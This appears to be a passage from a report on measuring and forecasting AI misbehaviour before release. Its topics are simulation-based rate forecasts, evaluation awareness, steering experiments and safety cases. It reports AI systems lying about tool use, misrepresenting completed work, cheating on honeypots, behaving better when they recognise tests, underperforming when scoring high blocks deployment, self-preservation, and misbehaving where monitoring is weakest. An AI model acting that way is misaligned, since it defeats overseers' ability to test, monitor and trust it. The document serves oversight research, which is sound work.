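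Simulation has a clear advantage, but the sample is small. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and simulation was right in all four while challenging prompts were right in two. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties, because no model failed any of the extremism prompts. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, simulation was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times.

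Assuming that nothing changes was harder to beat. For this comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. Simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that simulation is better). Three categories largely determined the result:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
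|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. The forecast was 21 times too low for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

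Simulation did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the old rate as a forecast in eight of them. That comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates from three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with observed rates, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates.

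### How many observed rates fell inside the interval

A 95% interval around each forecast should contain the observed rate about 95% of the time, if sampling noise is the only error. Williams and colleagues do not report whether this happened. The calculation below uses the rates and approximate sample sizes they published, but it is not theirs.

Take harassment first. The forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 corresponds to about 73 flagged replies among 200,000 simulated ones. Before the release, an evaluator could have printed it as 36.5 ± 8.4, or 28 to 45. The observed rate of 63.4 corresponds to about 444 flagged replies among 700,000 and has sampling noise of its own. For two counts k₁ and k₂ of rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is approximately

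√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂) = √(1/73 + 1/444) = 0.126

If noise were the only source of error, the two rates would therefore be within a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.126) = 1.28 of each other 95% of the time, which would put the observed rate between 29 and 47. The actual ratio was 1.74, so the observed rate was far outside that range.

The table repeats this for all 20 categories. The fourth column shows the ratio between the forecast and observed rates, with the higher divided by the lower, and the fifth shows the largest ratio that noise would explain.

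| Category | Forecast | Observed | Ratio | Noise allows | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 2.92 | No |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.54 | 3.54 | Borderline |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.03 | 1.56 | No |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.53 | 1.14 | No |
| Claims real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.24 | 1.46 | No |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 | 1.28 | No |
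| Mental health | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.68 | 2.34 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.56 | 1.71 | Yes |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 | 1.35 | No |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.49 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Claims background work | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.46 | 1.61 | Yes |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.37 | 1.09 | No |
| Needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.28 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Mentions being evaluated | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.23 | 2.67 | Yes |
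| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.20 | 1.17 | No |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.19 | 1.58 | Yes |
| Misrepresents completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.05 | 1.58 | Yes |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 | 1.48 | Yes |

Eight of the 20 observed rates are clearly outside their 95% intervals. The rate for extremism is right on the limit, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, puts it outside too. That makes nine, and noise alone would put only about one outside. The intervals therefore covered 55% of the observed rates instead of 95%. With only 20 categories, this figure is uncertain, ranging from about 34% to 74% even if the categories are treated as independent, but the whole range is far below 95%.

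In eight of the nine misses, the model misbehaved more often than forecast. For a decision about a release, that is the worse direction.

A larger sample would have narrowed the forecasts' intervals without correcting their errors, as in Messing's analysis of a single judge. The forecast for mental health was off by a factor of 1.68 but counts as a success, because only about six simulated replies were flagged and the interval is therefore very wide. The forecast for concealed uncertainty counts as a miss even though it was off by a factor of only 1.37, because hundreds of flagged replies made its interval narrow.

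The forecasts are still useful. The median ratio in the table is about 1.5, and few pre-release tests give any estimate of how often users will encounter a failure. But a reader who treated the sampling interval as a forecast range would have been wrong almost half the time.

### Errors from the simulation and from changed traffic

Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could find out where the errors came from. They ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. This splits the total error into two factors:

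observed / forecast = (observed / second simulation) × (second simulation / forecast)

The first factor compares real and simulated replies by the same model to the same kind of traffic, so it measures errors in the simulated environment. The second compares two simulations of the same model, one with old prefixes and one with new, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The two can partly cancel, so if the environment makes a forecast three times too low and the old traffic makes it two times too high, the forecast is only 1.5 times too low.

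The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses to generate replies, and says it has since fixed this.

That is partly reassuring, because engineers can improve a simulator but can't control what users write. However, all four models belong to one series, and traffic changed gradually between them. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

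Tool use is harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. This test used about 120,000 internal coding sessions and was separate from the ChatGPT forecasts.

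#### Cancelling a shared error

An evaluator can also correct for a faulty environment before a new model is released. The current model is already in use, so the evaluator can compare its simulated rate of misbehaviour with its real one. If the fault changes both models' simulated rates by the same factor, it cancels out of the ratio between them.

For harassment, simulating GPT-5.2 on its own traffic gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4. Scaling that forecast up to correct for the same proportional shortfall gives 36.5 × 56.0/37.6 = 54.4, which is much closer to the observed rate. Allowing for sampling noise in all four counts, the 95% range around the scaled forecast is about 37 to 80, which includes the observed 63.4.

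The published rates allow this correction for nine content categories. It reduces the median error from 1.49 to 1.25. Forecasts improve for harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, but get worse for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. The noise-only intervals now contain eight of the nine observed rates instead of five, partly because the correction uses two additional noisy counts, which widen the intervals.

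The main forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compare simulations of different models. A simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, produced about as much disallowed content as a simulation of GPT-5.5. Sexual content rose by 40% and harmful mental-health replies fell by about 40%, the only two content changes that were statistically significant at the 10% level. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories, and in 20 comparisons without any real change, up to two would be expected to pass by chance.

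The card also compares simulated GPT-5.5 with real GPT-5.5 to check the simulator, using the same noise formula as the table above but with 90% limits. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content, which was mostly consistent with noise, and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, where several categories fell outside the limits. The environment was therefore still imperfect in July 2026, after the changes to the software.

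#### Rates that change from week to week

An observed rate also depends on when it was measured. The figures for GPT-5.4 cover 12 to 26 March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared weeks within the earlier deployments and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during a single deployment than between one model and the next. The change between models was bigger only for the categories with the largest variation.

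Some of this variation comes from OpenAI updating system prompts while a model is in use, rather than from users. Whatever the cause, the rate in deployment changes over time, so a forecast could be right for the second week and wrong for the eighth. An interval based on 700,000 replies from one fortnight does not account for that change.

The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from conversations between 11 December and 31 January, so the newest were almost five weeks old at the launch on 5 March. The team chose a long window to cover seasonal changes, but now thinks the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

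### The threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

The 20 categories cover only known kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of 0.00286% (about one reply in 35,000) or higher. An audit of 700,000 real replies found none.

To set the threshold, the team assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that at most ten new kinds of behaviour existed. They allowed a 5% chance of missing one or more of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average in a sample of this size has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the threshold is 20/700,000.

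By the rule of three, zero occurrences in 700,000 replies would give an upper bound of 0.0004%, almost seven times lower. That bound would require an audit that can detect a new behaviour from a single example. Requiring ten examples is more realistic, but the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten examples is largely untested. The only support for it is retrospective. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common, in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. A subtle form of deception could appear fifty times without the audit flagging it as new.

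The figure also applies to an audit after release. A simulation of 200,000 replies, run before release under the same rules, has a threshold of 20 in 200,000, or 0.01%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, says the method can't be expected to measure known behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of this size would contain no example 37% of the time.

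Behaviour with a rate just below the 0.00286% threshold could still occur about 28 times in every million replies. That is too many for the most serious failures, for which Williams and colleagues recommend other methods, including the kind of importance sampling described in the previous section.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

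The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak support for using the forecasts to choose between models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and the grader relies on it to recognise misaligned behaviour. Without the reasoning, the average error for these categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

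*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. With that margin, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would mean a real rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. The errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

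The factor of 11 is a kind of error bar. Because it comes from comparing forecasts with outcomes, it includes error from changes in traffic and faults in the simulation, which a standard error leaves out.

### Intervals from past forecast errors

OpenAI's own records could supply narrower intervals of this type. An evaluator divides each past observed rate by its forecast, collects the ratios, and multiplies the new forecast by their range. If the new ratio is equally likely to fall at any rank among n earlier ones, it lies between the smallest and the largest with probability

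(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Williams and colleagues give forecast and observed rates for nine content categories at the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which makes 18 ratios. The smallest is 0.59 (non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2) and the largest is 4.0 (violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2). A new ratio should fall between these two about 89% of the time (17/19). A 95% interval calculated this way would require 39 past ratios.

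For GPT-5.4, this range contains all nine observed rates in the same categories. The sampling intervals contained five. The price is width, as the possible intervals for GPT-5.4's harassment rate show:

| Basis of the interval | Nominal level | Harassment per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise in the forecast | 95% | 28 to 45 |
| Sampling noise in both counts | 95% | 29 to 47 |
| Scaled by the simulation error for GPT-5.2 | 95% | 37 to 80 |
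| All 18 past ratios | 89% | 22 to 147 |
| The two past ratios for harassment | 95% | 39 to 119 |
| Observed rate | | 63.4 |

The interval from all 18 ratios doesn't understate the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be very useful. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0, and the interval would have allowed that rate to fall by more than half or to more than double.

The last interval uses past forecast errors from one category, harassment. The observed rate was 1.82 times the forecast for GPT-5.1 and 1.92 times for GPT-5.2. Multiplying the new forecast by the geometric average of these two ratios gives 68.3, close to the observed 63.4. The interval is wide even though the ratios nearly agree, because it uses a t distribution with only two past errors. The ratios could also agree by luck. For hate, the observed rate was 1.9 times the forecast at one release and 0.64 times at the next, so scaling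 by the first error would have made the second forecast worse.

The 89% also depends on treating the 18 ratios as independent draws, although they come from only two releases. All categories in a release share the same simulator and traffic, so their errors can move together. An evaluator who wants to predict errors at the next release therefore has something closer to two observations than 18, and would need data from more releases, rather than more categories, to solve this.

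Past forecast errors stop being a guide to future ones when the forecasting method changes. OpenAI reports that it had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the rates observed later. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, about a seventh of the rate observed for GPT-5.4, and a reader can't tell how much of that drop comes from the new simulation. Improving a simulator should reduce its errors, and a developer could measure the new errors by rerunning the simulator on earlier releases, as long as it still has the models and the conversations.

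The interval can also fail when new behaviour appears. The 18 ratios include nothing like calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. An evaluator who applied the range from the content categories would have forecast at most seven cases per 100,000, but there were 35. A new tool or a new group of users could cause similar errors in many categories at once.

The recorded errors may also misrepresent how the method performs across all candidate models, because a developer sees outcomes only for the models it releases. If it holds back models with high forecasts, the released ones will include a larger share whose forecasts were too low by chance.

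OpenAI has continued to use the method, including in a simulation of internal coding work that predicted GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI publishes the corresponding rates from real use, each release will add data that can be used to build such intervals.

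## Alignment tests that models recognise as tests

*Alignment tests* check whether a model will deceive people, sabotage work or resist being shut down. Unlike OpenAI's forecasts, which start from real conversations, most of these tests start from invented scenarios, and a model may notice that they are invented. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

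Reweighting can correct for an unrepresentative mix of prompts, but only if the test includes at least a few runs of every kind that occurs in use. If the model recognises every run as a test, no run shows how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested, so reweighting cannot correct for any difference.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem formally and distinguishes two reasons why a model's behaviour might depend on signs that it is being tested. The dependence can be incidental, because the model has overfitted to regularities in test prompts, or strategic, because the model pursues different objectives in different contexts. Both produce the same test results, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from those results.

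### An error that more runs do not shrink

Let s be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, t its failure rate in those runs, and d its failure rate in runs that it takes for real use. Then

observed rate = (1 − s) × d + s × t

observed rate − d = −s × (d − t)

The second line gives the error from using the observed rate to estimate d. This error does not depend on the number of runs. If the model fails less often when it recognises a test, d is larger than t, and the error makes the model look safer than it is.

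Suppose a model fails in 20 of 1,000 invented scenarios. The usual 95% interval for its failure rate is 2% ± 0.9 percentage points. Suppose also that the model recognised 400 of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in all of them. All 20 failures then come from the other 600, so the failure rate in scenarios it did not recognise as tests is about 3.3%, which is outside the interval.

Even the 3.3% holds only if the model would have failed as often in the 400 recognised scenarios, had it taken them for real, as it did in the other 600. But the scenarios with the strongest temptations may be the easiest to recognise. If the model would have failed in all 400, its failure rate across the 1,000 scenarios would be 42%. To narrow the range between 3.3% and 42%, the evaluator needs evidence about how the model behaves in those 400 scenarios when it doesn't recognise them as tests.

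### How often models recognise tests

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite Needham and colleagues (2025) for the term "evaluation awareness" and for early evidence of it in open models. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently said it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

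Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete conversation was real use or a test. They had a monitor check the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor looked for *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test when asked | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
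|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.9% | 0% | 0.84% |

The scheming tests check for covert misbehaviour, and the reward-hacking tests check whether a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The last four are capability tests.

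Sampling noise hardly matters in the first column. The smallest test, OpenAI-Proof QA, has 360 runs, and the Wilson interval around its 98.9% is about 97.2% to 99.6%. That interval reflects the variation expected from drawing a new set of similar questions, with the same model and detector. A stronger model might do better, although there is little room above 99%.

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real use largely came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

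These rates allow a worst-case calculation for a model that recognises tests as often as the detector does, never misbehaves when it recognises one, and misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real. In 10,000 scheming tests, it would fail to recognise about one, so the evaluator would almost certainly see no failures and could use the rule of three to report an upper bound of 0.03%. In real use, the model would misbehave in about 1.9% of conversations, some 60 times the bound. A test with 100,000 runs would probably also find no failures, and its bound would be ten times lower.

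This model is hypothetical, and the detector's task was easier than that of a model at work, because the detector saw the whole conversation and was asked whether the conversation was a test. Developers have therefore also looked inside models, as they work, for signs that they are aware of being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results from an "activation verbalizer", a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. Anthropic applied the tool to its automated audits, in which another model plays the user, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Of the model's turns, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested and 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the 7.6%, the model did not mention a test. In one such conversation, the simulated user seemed to be considering suicide. The model's written reasoning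 discussed a person in distress, while the tool's descriptions referred to a safety test.

For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's coding sessions and found internal signs of awareness in seven, or 0.3%. If the turns were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.1% to 0.5%. This interval applies to ordinary coding work, and Anthropic cautions that false suspicions could be more common in high-stakes use.

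Newer models appear to show more awareness, although Anthropic has changed how it measures this. In November 2026 it reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that an internal sign of awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The 43% can't be compared with the earlier 7.6%, because a transcript contains many turns. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has published an estimate related to s but none of d − t, and a reader needs both to correct a failure rate.

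### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real conversations in six open models. At each model's best layer, the probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time. Yet a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test. The probe's scores also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with rank correlations below 0.19 in every model. An evaluator who counts only statements like "this looks like a test" can therefore badly underestimate s.

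Training can unintentionally change how often a model mentions tests. OpenAI examined its model o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). During capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

In one scenario that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming later fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight, so the drop in misbehaviour may not mean that safety training succeeded.

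Awareness can also depend on the model's incentives. In one version of a test, OpenAI told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. In another version, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored below the threshold. During training, awareness increased significantly only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. A value of s measured in harmless scenarios may therefore be too low for the scenarios that matter most.

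A model that recognises a test may still behave badly. OpenAI found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour, and in many scenarios misbehaviour stayed common while metagaming increased. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes runs in which the model internally represented the scenario as fake, and as a test of whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. In such cases t could be higher than d, and the test would then overstate the risk. Anthropic also added a measure of harmful actions that a model takes after wrongly concluding that its situation isn't real. A model that tends to do this could cause harm in real use by mistaking it for a test.

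### Experiments that changed awareness

To estimate d − t, researchers have to change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the rest of the test the same. A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, did this with o3 in 2025. OpenAI later wrote that the study found the model's remarks about being in an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved.

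The simplest way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added a line to a *honeypot*, a scenario that tempts a model to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

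The chart's 95% intervals cover repeated runs of this one honeypot. They don't measure how the effect would vary across honeypots, and AISI's 225 restarts of a single incident have the same limitation. The 34% may also be lower than d, because the model could have recognised some of those runs as tests even without the added line.

Awareness of being tested could also distort comparisons between models. In similar environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in a coding task that was not built as a honeypot, and peralice's impression was that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders to a similar extent. If that is right, much of the gap reflects how well Fable 5.2 recognises honeypots. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

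Anthropic has instead changed test awareness inside the model by activation steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues used to weaken refusals. In audits of an early version of Mythos Preview, the company weakened patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test, to monitoring, and to behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with users who wanted help with misuse. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

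Anthropic charts these effects with 95% intervals around the average over audit transcripts. The intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of steering strength or of the examples that defined each pattern. Anthropic chose roughly the greatest strength that did not garble the output, so some awareness may have remained, and the full effect could be larger. Steering could also have made the model less cautious in general. As a control, Anthropic steered with unrelated patterns, such as the contrast between a train arriving and a train leaving, and saw smaller or non-significant effects. This shows that steering as such didn't cause the increase, but a pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this request is suspicious", and the control can't separate the two.

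*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to be less aware of being tested left its self-preservation rate almost unchanged, while steering it to be more aware lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. With more awareness, the share of answers containing words related to testing rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. By the formula, if s rises by 4.4 points, the observed rate can fall by at most 4.4 points, even if the model always fails when unaware and never when aware. The rate actually fell by 16.8 points, so either most of the added awareness did not show in the answers, or steering changed the behaviour in some other way.

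The failure rate t also depends on which kind of test the model believes it is taking. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B's reasoning on risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. That range is the spread across steering conditions, not a confidence interval. To check that the reasoning caused the difference, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, and 10 of 11 openings shifted compliance in the predicted direction. An intervention that halves overall awareness could therefore raise or lower the failure rate, depending on which kind of awareness it removes.

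*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it towards scheming, so such awareness is not evidence of hidden aims. A model that tries to please researchers might misbehave in a test because the scenario seems to call for it, and the test would then make the model look more misaligned than it is.

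Researchers can check these methods on a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known trait. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that prints a marker when it takes a prompt for a test. The marker rate fell close to zero when the model was told that the scenario was not an evaluation. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering also worked less well than telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation. An evaluator who writes "you are now deployed" into a system prompt may therefore fail to remove much of the awareness.

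### Can a safe test pass for a dangerous deployment?

Some safety researchers argue that a fully realistic alignment test is impossible. Evaluators must limit the harm an untrusted model can do in a test, but people deploy models to affect the world, which gives the models some power to cause harm. Every test therefore differs from deployment in at least this respect, and a capable model with bad intentions could look for the difference. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it saw something that could not occur in a test, such as a level of access no evaluator would grant, so it wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly.

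Measuring awareness has the same problem. An evaluator can compare a model's behaviour in a setting that looks like a test with its behaviour in one that looks like a deployment, but both settings are tests. If the model behaves equally well in both, it may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised both as tests.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether a given model can detect the difference. One proposal is to have skilled people try to tell tests from stand-in deployments. If they can't, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. The result would depend on how closely the stand-ins resemble real deployments, and it would not rule out other strategies, such as the model waiting for evidence that it has been in use for some time.

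More realistic scenarios help only if evaluators fix the cues that models use to recognise tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open models, found that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. The awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when the system prompt no longer asked the model to reflect on its own thinking. This fix is simple, but it changes the prompt, so the result applies to deployments without such instructions.

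Replaying real traffic removes many more of the cues that reveal a test, and the rates for simulated and real conversations in the table above are close. This is strong evidence for ordinary chat, where a reply can do little immediate harm and a safe simulation leaves out almost nothing. It is weaker evidence for agents that can move money or change live systems, because the evaluator has to replace those systems with imitations. Past conversations also contain few opportunities for a model to cause a catastrophe, and none that depend on capabilities the new model will be the first to have.

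Measurements of internal activity don't depend on what the model writes, but their accuracy is uncertain. In the Mythos Preview audits, Anthropic's probe for awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer. Researchers can compare the two tools with each other and with written reasoning, but they need readings from real deployments to confirm that a low reading means the model treats a situation as real. Anthropic's figure of seven turns in 2,700 is a start, but it comes from a low-stakes setting.

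Monitoring after release records what a model does when it has real power, so it is the most direct evidence about d. It comes too late to inform the decision to release, and it can't be the main protection against a failure that must not happen even once. A model may also respond to monitoring as it does to tests. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works where rules on data retention are strict and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. If its good behaviour depended on being watched, it could misbehave where the monitors collect the least data, and the rate measured in use would be too low, like the rate measured in tests.

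## How safety cases state uncertainty about untested conditions

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone can observe it in use, and tests never cover every condition that users will create. Some developers justify the decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear and railway engineers have written safety cases for decades. The writer of a safety case can describe uncertainty about untested conditions with a number, a verbal grade such as "very low", or a stated assumption.

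### Inability arguments

The simplest safety case argues that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It is now mainly of historical interest, since frontier models attack software competently in tests. The writer of the case

1. lists risk models, meaning ways in which the AI model could help an attacker,
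2. derives proxy tasks from them that evaluators can safely run,
3. specifies the tools and prompting that the AI model gets,
4. reports the results and argues that they rule out an unacceptable risk.

The argument uses measured numbers only in its last step. A confidence interval around the success rate measures uncertainty about how the AI model would perform on more proxy tasks of the same kind. It does not include the chance that the list of risk models is incomplete, or that an AI model that fails the proxy tasks could still help with a real attack.

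Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list such assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They consider it inappropriate to infer anything beyond the specific tests if a developer can't justify the assumptions. They think some assumptions about misuse could be justified, because evaluators can consult experts and test a version of the model without safety training. They are more doubtful that assumptions about autonomous models can be justified, because such a model might find a way to cause harm that no human considered and that doesn't require success at the proxy tasks.

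They would halt development unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". A regulator applying that rule would need a way to judge the probability, because a list of assumptions doesn't show how uncertain each one is.

### Verbal grades in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models and safeguards and gives each of four catastrophic risks a grade in words. Later documents changed some of the grades.

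| Date | Risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Harmful autonomous actions | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
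| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

The February summary attaches no probability to any of these grades, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000. One of the few numbers in the sabotage argument describes severity. Anthropic says it prioritises sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by a relative increase of 50% or more. The grades do show whether risk is rising or falling, and the April wording, from Anthropic's assessment of a newer model, is useful because it compares that model with earlier ones.

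Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a grade. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no reviewer can have before a release.

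In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how the model was used. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and detail of its questions, and said that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Of these concerns, a standard error would have covered only the sample size. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the argument relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, so readers could not redo the assessment.

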